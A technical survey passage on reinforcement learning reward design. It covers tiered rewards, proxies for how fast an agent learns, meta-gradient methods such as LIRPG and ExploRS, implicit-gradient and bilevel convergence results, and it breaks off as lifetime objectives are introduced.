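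For more than three tiers, the rule becomes r̂₁ < r̂₂/(1 − γ) < r̂₃/(1 − γ)² < … < r̂_k/(1 − γ)^(k−1) ≤ 0. All rewards are then zero or negative, which keeps the exploration benefit of a step penalty, and each tier is far better than the one below it. Zhou and colleagues tested this in a grid world where the agent must collect four flags in order before going to the goal. Q-learning was faster with the tiered reward than with either a step penalty or potential-based shaping with the tier rewards as the potential. Shaping did extremely badly when the Q-table started at zero. Since the potentials are negative, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is positive for a move within a tier, which removed the incentive to explore. Starting all Q-tables at 100,000 fixed this problem, but the tiered reward was still faster.

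In four other small worlds, agents took less time to reach the goal for the first time as the number of tiers rose. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the extra information about the environment that more tiers contain. The designer has to supply that information. In the chain and the open grid, for instance, they assigned tiers by distance to the goal.

### Whether the proxies carry over to deep learners

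Most of these experiments use tables with one entry for each state and action. A neural network shares its parameters across states, so an update in one state also changes the estimates in others.

Zhou and colleagues trained networks with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, on three grid tasks with image observations. Agents learned faster overall with three tiers than with either baseline, although shaping was ahead early in one task. More tiers did not always help. With γ = 0.99, each tier's reward is about 100 times that of the tier above it, so nine tiers run from 0 down to about −5 × 10¹⁴. Scaling the rewards to between −1 and 0 keeps training stable but makes the better tiers almost indistinguishable. Zhou and colleagues used γ = 0.5 to reduce this problem, but performance in the task with four rooms still fell beyond five tiers. The drawback of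 such a low discount factor is that a reward ten steps away keeps only 0.1% of its value.

In theory, the action gap should matter for networks as well. If each estimate is off by at most Λ, the agent can prefer the wrong action only in states with a gap of at most 2Λ, a condition that *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) uses to bound the effect of errors. According to *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), the wrong choices also lead the agent to collect less useful experience, which slows learning further. In *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions*, Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues (2026) added a layer to deep Q-networks (DQN) that shares value between the actions in a state. The layer increased action gaps and improved aggregate performance across 57 Atari games.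 But it also greatly reduced overestimation of values, so the result does not show how much the larger gaps contributed to the improvement.

*Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (Van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli, 2019) studies a 50-state chain in which neighbouring states shared parameters. Learning failed at low discount factors, and the usual explanation was that the gaps were too small. But multiplying all rewards by 100, which makes every gap 100 times larger, made no significant difference. This is compatible with the theory, since larger rewards also mean larger errors. The paper attributes the failure to uneven gaps instead. An approximator tends to spread its error fairly evenly over the states, so an error that is harmless where the gap is large can reverse the choice of action where the gap is small. Learning the logarithm of the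 values made the gaps more even and solved the problem on the chain. For a network, the smallest gap is therefore an incomplete score unless the designer also checks how much the gaps vary.

*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) reports the largest test of a computable proxy for learning speed on deep learners. The effective horizon is roughly the number of steps an agent must search exhaustively to find the best action, if it judges what comes afterwards by playing at random. One step was enough in 104 of the 155 deterministic games and grid worlds tested. PPO found an optimal policy in 80 of those 104, but in only 15 of the other 51. Across tasks, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual number of training steps was 0.81 for PPO and 0.74 for DQN.

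A reward designer needs to compare rewards within one task, where the proxy was much weaker. For 77 shaped versions of the grid worlds, the correlation between the predicted and actual change in training time was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. The calculation also requires a full table of the environment, which in some cases had over 100 million states. A designer who has such a table could usually solve the task without learning.

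Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, use an indicator that takes less computation and needs no model. They run the untrained policy for 20,000 steps and count how often it reaches the goal. About ten hits were enough to predict successful learning with a penalty of −1 per step. Using this check, they trained four real robots from camera images within two to three hours each. The count doesn't depend on the reward, so a designer can use it to judge whether a sparse reward will work, but not which of two rewards leads to faster learning.

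Their experiment with a simulated robot arm also shows a drawback of choosing the reward that teaches fastest. The arm learned fastest with a dense reward based on distance to the target and slowest with the step penalty. But after training, the step-penalty policies reached the target about three times as fast in the easy version of the task and twice as fast in the hard one. The episodes also ended under different rules, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

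In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose reward variance as the proxy for language models. Developers often fine-tune these models with a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Reward variance measures how much the reward model's scores differ among answers the language model is already likely to give. They prove that the time needed for a fixed improvement grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of this variance, so low variance makes training slow however accurately the reward model ranks answers. A developer can estimate the variance before training by sampling and scoring answers.

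In experiments with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the first-epoch gain in the training reward and 0.83 with the gain in the "ground truth" reward, which was another strong reward model. These figures come from only a handful of reward functions, all normalized to the same scale. One reward that ranked every pair of answers correctly but had low variance led to slower learning than less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, training on a less accurate reward raised the ground truth reward faster than training on the ground truth itself, but with longer training the gains levelled off sooner and could reverse. The best reward model differed from one language model to another, so a developer has to measure the variance again for each language model.

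## Learning an intrinsic reward by differentiating through the agent's update

The proxies in the previous section score a reward before training starts, and many of them need a model of the environment. An agent with no model and no expert can instead evaluate its reward during training. It updates its policy with the current reward, estimates how the update changed the task return, and adjusts the reward so that the next update works better. PGRD did something similar for planning agents by differentiating through the planner. A policy-gradient update is also a differentiable function of the reward, so in 2018 Zheng and colleagues built LIRPG (Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient), which learns a reward while the agent learns its policy. LIRPG adjusts the reward using the meta-gradient, the derivative of the task return with respect to the reward parameters, taken through one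 or more learning updates.

### The LIRPG update

The agent has a policy π_θ and an intrinsic reward ρ_φ(s, a), a learned number that it adds to the task reward at every step. It trains on r̂ = r + cρ_φ, where c is a fixed weight. In each round it plays one episode. Let G_t be the discounted sum of task rewards from step t onwards, and Ĝ_t the same sum for the training reward. The agent first takes an ordinary policy-gradient step on the training reward:

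θ′ = θ + α Σ_t Ĝ_t ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t).

The reward parameters φ have no direct effect on the task return J. They matter only because they change θ′, so the chain rule gives

∇_φ J(θ′) = (∂θ′/∂φ)ᵀ ∇_θ′ J(θ′).

The first factor describes how φ moved the policy, and the second describes how moving the policy changes the task return. LIRPG treats the old parameters θ as a constant, and the task reward does not depend on φ, so only the intrinsic part of Ĝ_t contributes to the first factor:

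∂θ′/∂φ = αc Σ_t ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) [ Σ_{i≥t} γ^{i−t} ∇_φ ρ_φ(s_i, a_i) ]ᵀ.

The second factor is the policy gradient at θ′. Estimating it directly would take a new episode with the updated policy, and every round would then need two episodes. Zheng and colleagues reuse the old episode and correct for the mismatch with importance weights:

∇_θ′ J(θ′) ≈ Σ_t G_t ∇_θ′ π_θ′(a_t | s_t) / π_θ(a_t | s_t).

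Dividing by the old probability means that an action the new policy takes twice as often counts double. The correction ignores changes in later actions and in which states the agent reaches, so it is accurate only while θ′ stays close to θ. The round ends with a step on the reward parameters,

φ ← φ + β ∇_φ J(θ′),

and the next round starts from θ′.

The policy step uses Ĝ_t, but the reward step uses G_t, which leaves out the intrinsic reward. If the reward step also counted intrinsic reward, updating φ could increase the objective just by making ρ_φ larger.

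The formulas are easier to read when ρ_φ is a table with one entry per state and action. An intrinsic reward at step i strengthens every action that the agent took up to and including step i. The meta-gradient raises the entry for the state and action at step i if strengthening those actions would raise the task return, and lowers it if the return would fall.

### A two-action example

Suppose an episode consists of one choice between two actions, with task rewards of 1 and 0. The policy is a softmax over two logits that start at zero, so each action initially has probability 0.5. Both intrinsic rewards also start at zero, and α and c are 1. We use expected updates to avoid sampling noise.

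The policy gradient is 0.25 for the first logit and −0.25 for the second. After the update the logits differ by 0.5, and the good action has probability 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5)) ≈ 0.62. For general rewards the difference between the logits would be half of r̂₁ − r̂₂. Raising the intrinsic reward of the good action by a small amount therefore raises this difference by half as much, and the meta-gradient is

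∂J/∂ρ₁ = 0.62 × 0.38 × 0.5 × (r₁ − r₂) ≈ +0.12.

For the bad action it is −0.12. The reward step widens the gap between the actions, so later policy steps towards the good action are larger.

A larger step size would have the same effect. With an intrinsic gap of 1 in favour of the good action, r̂₁ − r̂₂ is 2, and the updated probability is 0.73. The agent would get the same result from the task reward alone with α = 2. The learned reward contains no information about this problem that the task reward lacks, so a designer could have tuned α instead.

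In longer tasks, an intrinsic reward can do more than a step size. In the corridor, the task reward arrives only at the end, and the return after an early step to the right also depends on every later move. An intrinsic reward for that step arrives immediately. It can also strengthen some actions and weaken others, while the step size α scales every update by the same factor.

The meta-gradient contains the factor r₁ − r₂, so it is zero when the two task rewards are equal. Every policy then has the same return, which leaves no signal for learning the intrinsic reward.

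### Atari and MuJoCo experiments

Zheng and colleagues first tested LIRPG on 15 Atari games with A2C, a policy-gradient method that also learns a value estimate to reduce noise. They chose games in which A2C was known to perform well but learned slowly enough to leave room for improvement. A convolutional network computed the intrinsic reward, between −1 and 1, from the last four screens. The weight c was at most 0.05, but with their discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 0.05 on every step adds up to 5, compared with a task reward of at most 1 for a single step.

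Over 5 runs of 50 million steps per game, the LIRPG agent outscored plain A2C on all 15 games, and by more than 10 percent on 9 of them. Part of the improvement might come from rewarding the agent for staying alive, which helps in most shooting games, so Zheng and colleagues also trained A2C with a constant bonus of 0.01 per step. LIRPG still did better than this version on all the games except Space Invaders and Asterix.

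The tuning makes these results hard to interpret. For each game, Zheng and colleagues searched six values of c and four values of another reward-module setting, then plotted the best result. They ran plain A2C with its default settings, without searching over its step size or exploration settings. The best of up to 24 noisy averages will usually beat a single one even if the intrinsic reward does nothing, so winning on all 15 games is weaker evidence than it seems. The larger gains are harder to explain this way, but we can't tell from this experiment how much of the gain ordinary tuning of A2C would have produced.

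To see what the network had learned, they froze the policy and the reward after a good run and recorded 100,000 further steps. The intrinsic reward for most actions varied widely during play, so the network had learned more than a fixed preference for certain actions.

The second set of experiments is more convincing about tuning. It used five tasks from MuJoCo, a physics simulator, in which the agent controls a simulated body such as a one-legged hopper or a humanoid. Zheng and colleagues made the tasks harder by giving the agent its accumulated task reward only every 20 steps. The learner was PPO, with 10 runs of a million steps per task. LIRPG clearly improved on PPO in four tasks and did worse in the fifth, Ant. LIRPG used the same settings in all five tasks, while the baseline with a survival bonus used the best of four bonus sizes for each task. LIRPG still beat that baseline in four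 tasks and matched it in HalfCheetah.

In another test on the same tasks, the policy trained on the intrinsic reward alone, so the task reward affected it only through φ. Performance was similar to training with both rewards in three tasks, worse in Hopper and better in HalfCheetah. A survival bonus alone would have given the agent no reason to move forward, so the learned reward must have captured much of the task. But the two conditions may have differed little to begin with, because in the MuJoCo experiments Zheng and colleagues multiplied the task reward by 0.01 and gave the intrinsic reward a weight of 1.

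### Meta-gradients for the discount factor

At about the same time, *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, van Hasselt and Silver, 2018) applied the same idea to two other parts of the return, the discount factor γ and the bootstrapping parameter. The bootstrapping parameter controls how much the agent relies on its own value estimates instead of the rewards it later observes. A low γ can speed up learning but also make the agent short-sighted, so the agent trains with an adjustable γ, while a fixed reference value γ′ defines good performance in the outer problem. This reference value has the same role as the task reward in LIRPG.

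Xu and colleagues tested the method on 57 Atari games, with 200 million frames per game. Test games began from positions that human players had reached. The median score was 292.9% of the human level when the agent adapted both the discount factor γ and the bootstrapping parameter, compared with 211.9% when γ was fixed at 0.995, a value they had tuned by hand. Most of the gain came from adapting γ. Adapting the bootstrapping parameter alone changed little, and it lowered the median in two of four comparisons.

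Two features of this method address weaknesses in LIRPG. First, Xu and colleagues evaluate each update on different experience from that used to make it. When LIRPG uses the same episode for both steps, a lucky episode makes the policy favour the actions taken in it, and is then used as evidence that the update was good. Xu and colleagues warn that this may cause problems in highly random environments. Their large experiments needed no extra data to avoid this, because experience used to train the agent can also be used to evaluate updates based on other experience.

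The second feature addresses the agent's value estimates, which still describe the old training return whenever that return changes. Xu and colleagues give the current γ to the policy and value networks as an additional input, so that the networks can learn what to do for different values of γ. With an adaptive γ, the median was 267.9% with this input. Without it, the median was 183%, which is worse than not adapting γ at all. LIRPG also changes its training reward throughout learning, but it has no such input. Adding one is simple for one or two numbers but harder for an intrinsic reward, which may have thousands of parameters.

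### Short-horizon bias

Because LIRPG looks only one update ahead, it can favour rewards that help immediately over rewards that help later. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) analysed the same problem for step sizes in supervised learning.

Their simplest case is a bowl-shaped loss function in 1,000 dimensions, steep in some directions and almost flat in others. Noise in the gradients makes the parameters jump back and forth across the steep directions, and a smaller step size reduces the jumping at once. A rule that minimizes the loss one step ahead therefore cuts the step size early, and the parameters then hardly move along the flat directions. After 250 steps, the expected loss was 63.86 with step sizes and momentum chosen this way, 42.19 with the best constant settings, and 4.25 with a schedule optimized for the whole run.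 The bias disappears when there is no noise, or when the curvature and noise are the same in every direction, and optimizing one step ahead then gives the best schedule.

Wu and colleagues found the same effect in neural networks. On MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, they tuned one step-size schedule to minimize the loss after 100 steps and another to minimize the loss after 20,000. After 20,000 steps of training, the network using the first schedule had a training loss more than a thousand times that of the network using the second. They also tried adjusting the step size during training by looking five steps ahead, but the step size quickly fell so low that progress nearly stopped.

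These experiments did not involve rewards, so the size of the effect in LIRPG is uncertain. The same mechanism could operate there, because an intrinsic reward can act as a step size. In a noisy task, the one-step meta-gradient might favour intrinsic rewards that partly cancel the task reward and so make the updates smaller. Reusing episodes could instead make them larger. When Wu and colleagues used a single batch of data for all five steps of the lookahead, noise no longer penalized large steps, and the step size grew until training became unstable. LIRPG also evaluates each update on the data used to compute it, although the limits on ρ_φ and c restrict the size of its updates.

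An obvious remedy is to differentiate through more updates. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020) keeps the parameters of the learned objective fixed for M updates and differentiates through all of them. The same scheme can be applied to intrinsic rewards. But the usual way of computing the gradient stores the agent's parameters at every update, so memory use grows with M. The MNIST result also suggests that even 100 updates can be far too few. Other methods compute the gradient at the point where training has converged, or evaluate a reward over a whole training run.

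Xu and colleagues' method can keep a fading record of how earlier updates depended on γ, with little overhead, but they don't use this record in the Atari experiments and say that the immediate effect may often be enough. Wu and colleagues suggest addressing the causes of the bias with larger batches or with optimizers that even out the curvature, but they leave open whether existing methods can do this well enough.

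An intrinsic reward can also be learned without differentiating through the agent's update. Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele (2024), in *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards*, treat the reward function as a second agent, whose actions are the rewards, and train it with PPO. This takes less computation per outer update and works even if the policy's learning rule is not differentiable. However, Pappalardo and colleagues acknowledge that the outer learner may get a noisier signal, because it has to learn by trial and error how rewards affect learning.

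### When the agent never finds the task reward

A longer horizon does not help an agent that never encounters the task reward, because the meta-gradient is then zero, as in the corridor before the first success. The Atari results provide little evidence about this case, since Zheng and colleagues chose games in which A2C already scored well.

Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2022), in *Exploration-Guided Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Rewards*, address it with a method called ExploRS. The training reward has three parts,

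r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + ρ_φ(s, a) + B(s),

where B(s) is the bonus for rarely seen states. If n(s) is the number of visits so far to s, or to a group of similar states that contains it, the bonus is

B(s) = κ / √( (κ/B_max)² + n(s) ).

The bonus starts at B_max and shrinks with every visit. With κ and B_max both set to 1, it falls from 1 to 0.1 after 99 visits. It keeps the agent exploring until it finds some task reward, after which the learned term has a signal.

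ExploRS also simplifies the meta-gradient. Devidze and colleagues replace the real learner in the derivation with a simple stand-in, which has one logit per state and action and takes a single policy-gradient step. If the stand-in counts only the immediate training reward, the meta-gradient becomes

α E[ μ(s, a) · A(s, a) · ∇_φ ( ρ_φ(s, a) − Σ_b π(b | s) ρ_φ(s, b) ) ],

where μ(s, a) measures how often the agent takes action a in state s, and A(s, a) is the advantage, the difference between the task return after that action and the average task return from that state. The update raises an action's intrinsic reward, compared with the other actions in the same state, if the action leads to more task return than average. In the two-action example this gives a meta-gradient of 0.125 for the good action, and LIRPG gives 0.1175. The small difference arises because ExploRS takes the second factor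 of the chain rule at the old policy.

The new formula contains no derivative of the policy. The agent needs only recorded episodes and an estimate of state values under the task reward, so ExploRS, unlike LIRPG, also works with Q-learning. In practice, the agent updates its policy more often than its reward to keep learning stable.

In the two-armed chain described earlier, with arms of length 20, adding only the learned reward leaves the lower bound on the number of steps as high as with the task reward alone. Adding only the bonus cuts the number of steps to 840, and adding both cuts it to at most 42. Here the bonus solves the hard part of the problem, and with the learned reward the agent then doesn't have to reach the exit repeatedly.

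The experiments use a similar chain, in which the goal is 20 cells to the right of the start and the chain extends 40 cells to the left. An episode lasts 40 steps, and 5% of actions are random. An agent that moves at random earns the goal reward of 1 in fewer than one episode in a thousand. One version of the chain also has a distractor, a state on the left where the agent can collect a reward of 0.01. Devidze and colleagues compared ExploRS with the task reward alone, with each of its two additions alone, and with two other methods that learn a reward. Over 20 runs, ExploRS did best with and without the distractor, both for Q-learning and for REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method.

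With the distractor present, the three methods that learned a reward but had no bonus could fail or settle on a poor policy, as expected from the meta-gradient. An agent that has found only the distractor has evidence for going left and none for going right, so the learned reward strengthens the moves to the left. The bonus counteracts this because it fades around the distractor and stays high in the unexplored part of the chain. With only a bonus, however, the agent keeps exploring after it has found the goal.

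The second environment is a grid of four rooms with a goal in one of them, again with an optional distractor worth 0.01. ExploRS did best there too, with the same settings as in the chain. In the third, the agent moves along a line and must pick up the right one of ten keys at one end and carry it to the other. The distractor is a reward of 0.01 for arriving without the right key. In this environment, a small neural network replaces the tables for both the policy and the learned reward. From the three environments, Devidze and colleagues conclude that ExploRS is effective when rewards are sparse or noisy.

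According to a footnote in Devidze's thesis, the LIRPG baseline is a variant of ExploRS that has no bonus and whose stand-in learner counts all future rewards. It does not compute the original meta-gradient. The experiments therefore support adding a bonus to a learned reward, but they do not test the algorithm of Zheng and colleagues.

The environments are also small enough for visit counts to work well. In a large or continuous environment, almost every state is new, so the counts are useful only if the designer groups the states sensibly. The bonus fades before the agent reaches the goal if the groups are too coarse, and if they are too fine, the agent receives a bonus almost everywhere, so the bonus no longer guides it.

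## Computing the outer gradient when the agent is trained to convergence

LIRPG differentiates through one policy update, and extending this to more updates requires storing each of them. If the agent trains until its policy stops changing, the designer doesn't need to store the updates. A converged policy satisfies an equation, which the designer can differentiate to find how the policy changes with the reward.

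### Differentiating the convergence condition

Let g(θ, φ) be the expected policy-gradient update on the training reward with parameters φ. Training has converged when

g(θ(φ), φ) = 0.

If the agent trains to convergence for every φ, the left-hand side is zero everywhere, so its total derivative is zero too:

∂g/∂φ + H · dθ/dφ = 0, where H = ∂g/∂θ.

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training objective with respect to the policy parameters. Solving for dθ/dφ and applying the chain rule gives the implicit gradient:

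dθ/dφ = −H⁻¹ · ∂g/∂φ,

dJ/dφ = −(∇_θ J)ᵀ H⁻¹ · ∂g/∂φ.

Everything in the formula refers to the end point, not to the updates that led there.

The two-action problem from the previous section, with task rewards of 1 and 0, shows the formula at work. Let θ be the difference between the two logits, p the probability of the good action, and D = r̂₁ − r̂₂ the gap between the training rewards. With these rewards alone, training never converges, because any positive D keeps pushing θ upwards. A common remedy is an entropy bonus, which pays the agent for acting randomly by adding −τ log π(a | s) to each reward. (A larger τ makes the agent more random here, the reverse of its role in PGRD.) The update is then

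g = p(1 − p)(D − τθ),

which is zero at θ = D/τ. There H = −τp(1 − p) and ∂g/∂D = p(1 − p), so dθ/dD = 1/τ. The task return is p, and its derivative with respect to D is p(1 − p)/τ. With τ = 0.5 and D = 1, the agent picks the good action 88% of the time and the derivative is 0.21.

This signal comes entirely from the entropy bonus. Without the bonus, the best policy always picks the good action for any positive D, so a larger D cannot improve it. Raising D helps only by outweighing the bonus, which the designer could also do by lowering τ.

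### Avoiding the inverse Hessian

Inverting H is the obstacle in larger problems. For a policy with a million parameters, H has 10¹² entries, which take up about four terabytes at four bytes each, and inverting it would take far longer than computing it.

Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, get around this in a method called BARFI, which learns how to combine a task reward with a designer's hints. The formula needs only the product of the vector ∇_θ J with H⁻¹, and BARFI approximates that product with a Neumann series, the matrix version of 1/(1 − x) = 1 + x + x² + …. At a strict maximum of the training objective, M = −H has only positive eigenvalues, and

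M⁻¹ = η [ I + (I − ηM) + (I − ηM)² + … ]

for a small enough η. The algorithm starts from v = ∇_θ J, multiplies it by (I − ηM) again and again, and adds up the results.

The program can do these multiplications without forming M. To multiply v by the Hessian, it computes the single number v · g(θ, φ) and differentiates it with respect to θ, holding v fixed. Standard software computes this Hessian-vector product with about as much computation as a few ordinary gradients. One more derivative of the same kind, with respect to φ, completes the formula.

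Differentiating through 1,000 updates of a million-parameter policy requires storing at least a billion numbers, or four gigabytes. BARFI needs only a handful of vectors of a million entries each, however long the agent has trained. Gupta and colleagues compared it with a version that stores the updates, using a simulated running robot. The stored-update version's memory and computing time grew with the number of updates, and they advise against using it. The implicit method still requires training the agent, but BARFI makes this less demanding by training on recorded episodes and starting each inner problem from the previous policy.

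Truncating the series can bring back the short-horizon bias, because the first n terms equal the derivative through n plain gradient steps of size η taken at the converged policy. For example, if ηM has eigenvalues of 1 and 0.01, five terms capture the full effect in the first direction but only about 5% of it in the second, where the training objective is almost flat.

### Where reinforcement learning breaks the assumptions

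The derivation assumes a converged learner, an invertible Hessian, and a locally unique solution, so that a small change in the reward changes the policy only slightly. All of these assumptions can fail in reinforcement learning.

Real agents stop after a fixed number of noisy updates, so g is not exactly zero. Gupta and colleagues note that the resulting error stays bounded if the agent stops close to the optimum. However, some algorithms, including deep Q-networks, can diverge instead of approaching it.

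The Hessian of the objective is often singular for a softmax policy, because adding the same number to every logit in a state leaves all probabilities, and therefore the objective, unchanged. A small penalty on the size of θ removes this problem by making one of the equivalent settings better than the rest.

A different kind of flatness arises because small changes in r̂ usually leave the best policy unchanged, so J(θ(φ)) is constant over large regions and jumps at their borders. In the two-action problem without an entropy bonus, the return is 1 for every positive D and 0 for every negative D, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at D = 0, where it doesn't exist. At D = 0 every policy is optimal for the training reward, so the return depends on where the learner started as well as on φ.

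Entropy bonuses and parameter penalties smooth out the jumps, but only if they are fairly strong. When τ = 0.1, the derivative is 2.5 at D = 0 but only 0.00045 at D = 1, compared with 0.21 at D = 1 when τ = 0.5. A designer who wants a useful gradient therefore has to accept a somewhat different inner problem.

### Convergence guarantees without convexity

Most of the general theory of bilevel optimization assumes that the inner problem is strongly convex or satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition. Under the PL condition, the squared gradient norm is at least a fixed positive multiple of the gap between the current and the best value, so a learner cannot stall at a poor solution. Policy optimization is not convex even with an entropy bonus, and it satisfies only weaker versions of the PL condition. Since 2024, several papers have tried to prove convergence anyway.

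Their results give the number of samples an algorithm needs to bring the squared norm of the outer gradient below ε. A rate of ε⁻³ means halving ε takes about eight times as many samples. The rates leave out logarithmic factors and constants, which can be very large.

Yang, Gao and Yuan (2025), in *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity*, replace the general convergence condition with one specific to reinforcement learning. With an entropy bonus, the best policy has a known form: π\*(a | s) is proportional to exp(Q\*(s, a)/τ). The values solve a smoothed Bellman equation that always has exactly one solution, because each application of it shrinks errors by the factor γ. Differentiating the policy gives

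∇_φ log π\*(a | s) = [ ∇_φ Q\*(s, a) − ∇_φ V\*(s) ] / τ.

This formula has the same form as PGRD's derivative with unlimited planning depth. The two gradients on the right are discounted sums of ∇_φ r̂ along the agent's path, so an algorithm can estimate them by treating ∇_φ r̂ as a reward. The formula does not contain the policy's Hessian. The proofs cover finite sets of states and actions, and the sampled version needs about ε⁻³·⁵ samples.

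Penalty methods avoid second derivatives in another way. Write Ĵ for the return under the training reward plus the entropy bonus. Instead of insisting that the policy maximize Ĵ, the designer charges it for falling short:

maximize over φ and π: J(π) − (1/w) [ max_π′ Ĵ(π′) − Ĵ(π) ].

As w shrinks, the penalty grows and the problem approaches the original one. The method trains two policies, one on the training reward r̂ alone and one on r̂ plus w times the task reward. It then raises r̂ where the second policy visits more often than the first. In the two-action problem, the policies have θ = D/τ and θ = (D + w)/τ. With w = 0.1, τ = 0.5 and D = 1, their probabilities of choosing the good action differ by 0.0195. Dividing by w gives 0.195, close to the exact gradient, 0.21.

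Dividing by w also magnifies the sampling noise, so a small w needs large batches, while a large w makes the gradient inaccurate. This trade-off is why the best earlier penalty method (Gaur et al., 2025) needs ε⁻³ samples. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) avoids it by extending the approach of Yang and colleagues to continuous states and to policies that cannot represent π\* exactly. The method needs ε⁻² samples and drops two earlier assumptions, a PL condition involving the outer objective and a globally unique inner solution. It still assumes the PL condition for the inner problem and an invertible Hessian at the solution that the learner finds. The guarantee also includes an error that more samples do not remove if the policy or value network fits poorly.

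These methods solve the inner problem almost completely before each change of reward, and they never remove the entropy bonus. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a penalty method that updates the reward, both policies and their value estimates in a single loop, with the reward changing most slowly. With a fixed entropy bonus, the algorithm needs ε⁻³ samples. If the bonus fades to zero, the algorithm converges to a solution of the original problem but needs ε⁻¹⁰ samples, so halving ε takes about a thousand times as many.

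I doubt that this last guarantee covers even simple cases. The algorithm never computes a Hessian, but the proof assumes that the Hessian is invertible for every policy and every τ, with one lower bound for all of them. The softmax policies in the analysis have the flat directions described above. Even with a single logit, as in the two-action problem, H = −τp(1 − p) goes to zero as τ does.

Zeng and colleagues tested the algorithm on placing a goal in a 10 × 10 grid, where a fading bonus led to a better solution than a large or a small fixed one. They also trained a small language model to write cheerful tweets, using an automatic sentiment score in place of human judges. Developers usually fit the reward model first, then freeze it while the language model trains. The bilevel version keeps refitting the reward model and accounts for how each change affects the texts the language model will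 write. In the learning curves, it beat both the usual procedure and a simpler alternating one. The theorems do not apply to this experiment because the entropy weight was zero throughout, and the networks had only four layers, so the results give little evidence about models of practical size.

### Constrained learners and learners observed from outside

A safety constraint on the agent makes the solution even less regular, because a small change in the reward can change which constraints bind. In *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses*, Saxena and Aggarwal (2026) avoid differentiating the exact solution by defining the outer objective as the expected performance of the policy that a fixed, randomized training algorithm returns.

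One way to compute the outer gradient is to replace every reward during training with a weighted coin toss. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, a reward of 0.5 becomes +2 with probability 0.625 and −2 with probability 0.375, which averages 0.5. The reward parameters then affect training only through the probabilities of the tosses, so the designer can treat a whole training run like one episode in a policy-gradient method and make the tosses that preceded good results more likely. This method doesn't require a unique solution, an inner PL condition or an inverse Hessian, but it does need a simulator that can restart from visited states. It takes about ε⁻⁸ samples when the inner and outer problems have the same target accuracy ε.

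| Method | Assumption or restriction removed | Samples | Increase when ε halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | convex inner problem | ε⁻³·⁵ | 11 times |
| Zeng and colleagues, fixed bonus | near-complete training before each reward change | ε⁻³ | 8 times |
| Zeng and colleagues, fading bonus | permanent entropy bonus | ε⁻¹⁰ | 1,024 times |
| Saxena and colleagues | outer PL condition, globally unique inner solution | ε⁻² | 4 times |
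| Saxena and Aggarwal | unique inner solution, inner PL condition, invertible Hessian | ε⁻⁸ | 256 times |

All of these methods assume that the designer knows the reward on which the agent trains. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) considers a learner, such as a human driver, whose behaviour the designer can observe but whose reward is unknown. The designer adjusts the environment's dynamics instead of the reward. Inverse reinforcement learning can estimate a reward from behaviour, but only up to potential-based shaping, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

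That ambiguity matters because two rewards that explain the behaviour equally well can give different outer gradients. Shaping by Φ lowers the learner's value of each state s by Φ(s), and the effect of a change in dynamics depends on the values of the states it makes more likely. Kusaka and colleagues prove that the error cancels if the reward is linear in known features and the designer combines observations from sufficiently varied dynamics. The designer's own adjustments tend to supply this variety. In their experiments, the method performed about as well as one given the learner's reward.

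### What a stationary point guarantees

The convergence theorems guarantee an approximate stationary point, meaning a reward at which the outer gradient is small. No small change to such a reward would improve the task return much, but a very different reward might be far better.

In the two-action problem with τ = 0.1, setting D to −1 makes the training reward favour the wrong action, which the agent then picks 99.995% of the time. The outer gradient is 0.00045 and its square is about 2 × 10⁻⁷, so this reward passes the test for any ε above that. An algorithm that started at D = −1 could then stop immediately and still satisfy its guarantee.

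The sample counts measure how much experience the search for the reward takes, not how fast an agent learns from the finished reward. Most of these objectives score only the converged policy, so learning speed has no effect on them. The constrained method is a partial exception, because its training algorithm returns a policy picked at random from the whole run. Its objective therefore averages over training and favours rewards that work early, although this effect fades as the runs get longer. Gupta and colleagues address speed directly by penalizing the agent's discount factor in the outer objective.

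## Judging a reward by a whole training run: lifetime objectives, evolution and language-model search

The outer problem can score a training reward by the task reward the agent earns over its whole training run. A training reward then scores well if the agent quickly becomes good at the task and stays good. This better accounts for learning speed, which scoring only the converged policy ignores, and for long-term effects, which LIRPG misses by scoring a single update. However, each evaluation requires a full run or an estimate of how the run would have continued.

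### The lifetime objective

In their 2020 follow-up to LIRPG, Zheng and colleagues call the whole run a lifetime. It starts with a random policy and a task from some distribution, and it lasts for many episodes. The lifetime return is the discounted sum of task rewards across all of them,

G_life = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

and the sum does not stop when an episode does. The outer problem is to find the reward parameters φ with the highest expected lifetime return. Only φ passes from one lifetime to the next.

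The policy trains on the intrinsic reward alone. A recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of its earlier inputs, computes this reward from all the states, actions, task rewards and episode endings in the lifetime so far.

The policy parameters θ_t at step t depend on φ through all the earlier updates, so the meta-gradient is

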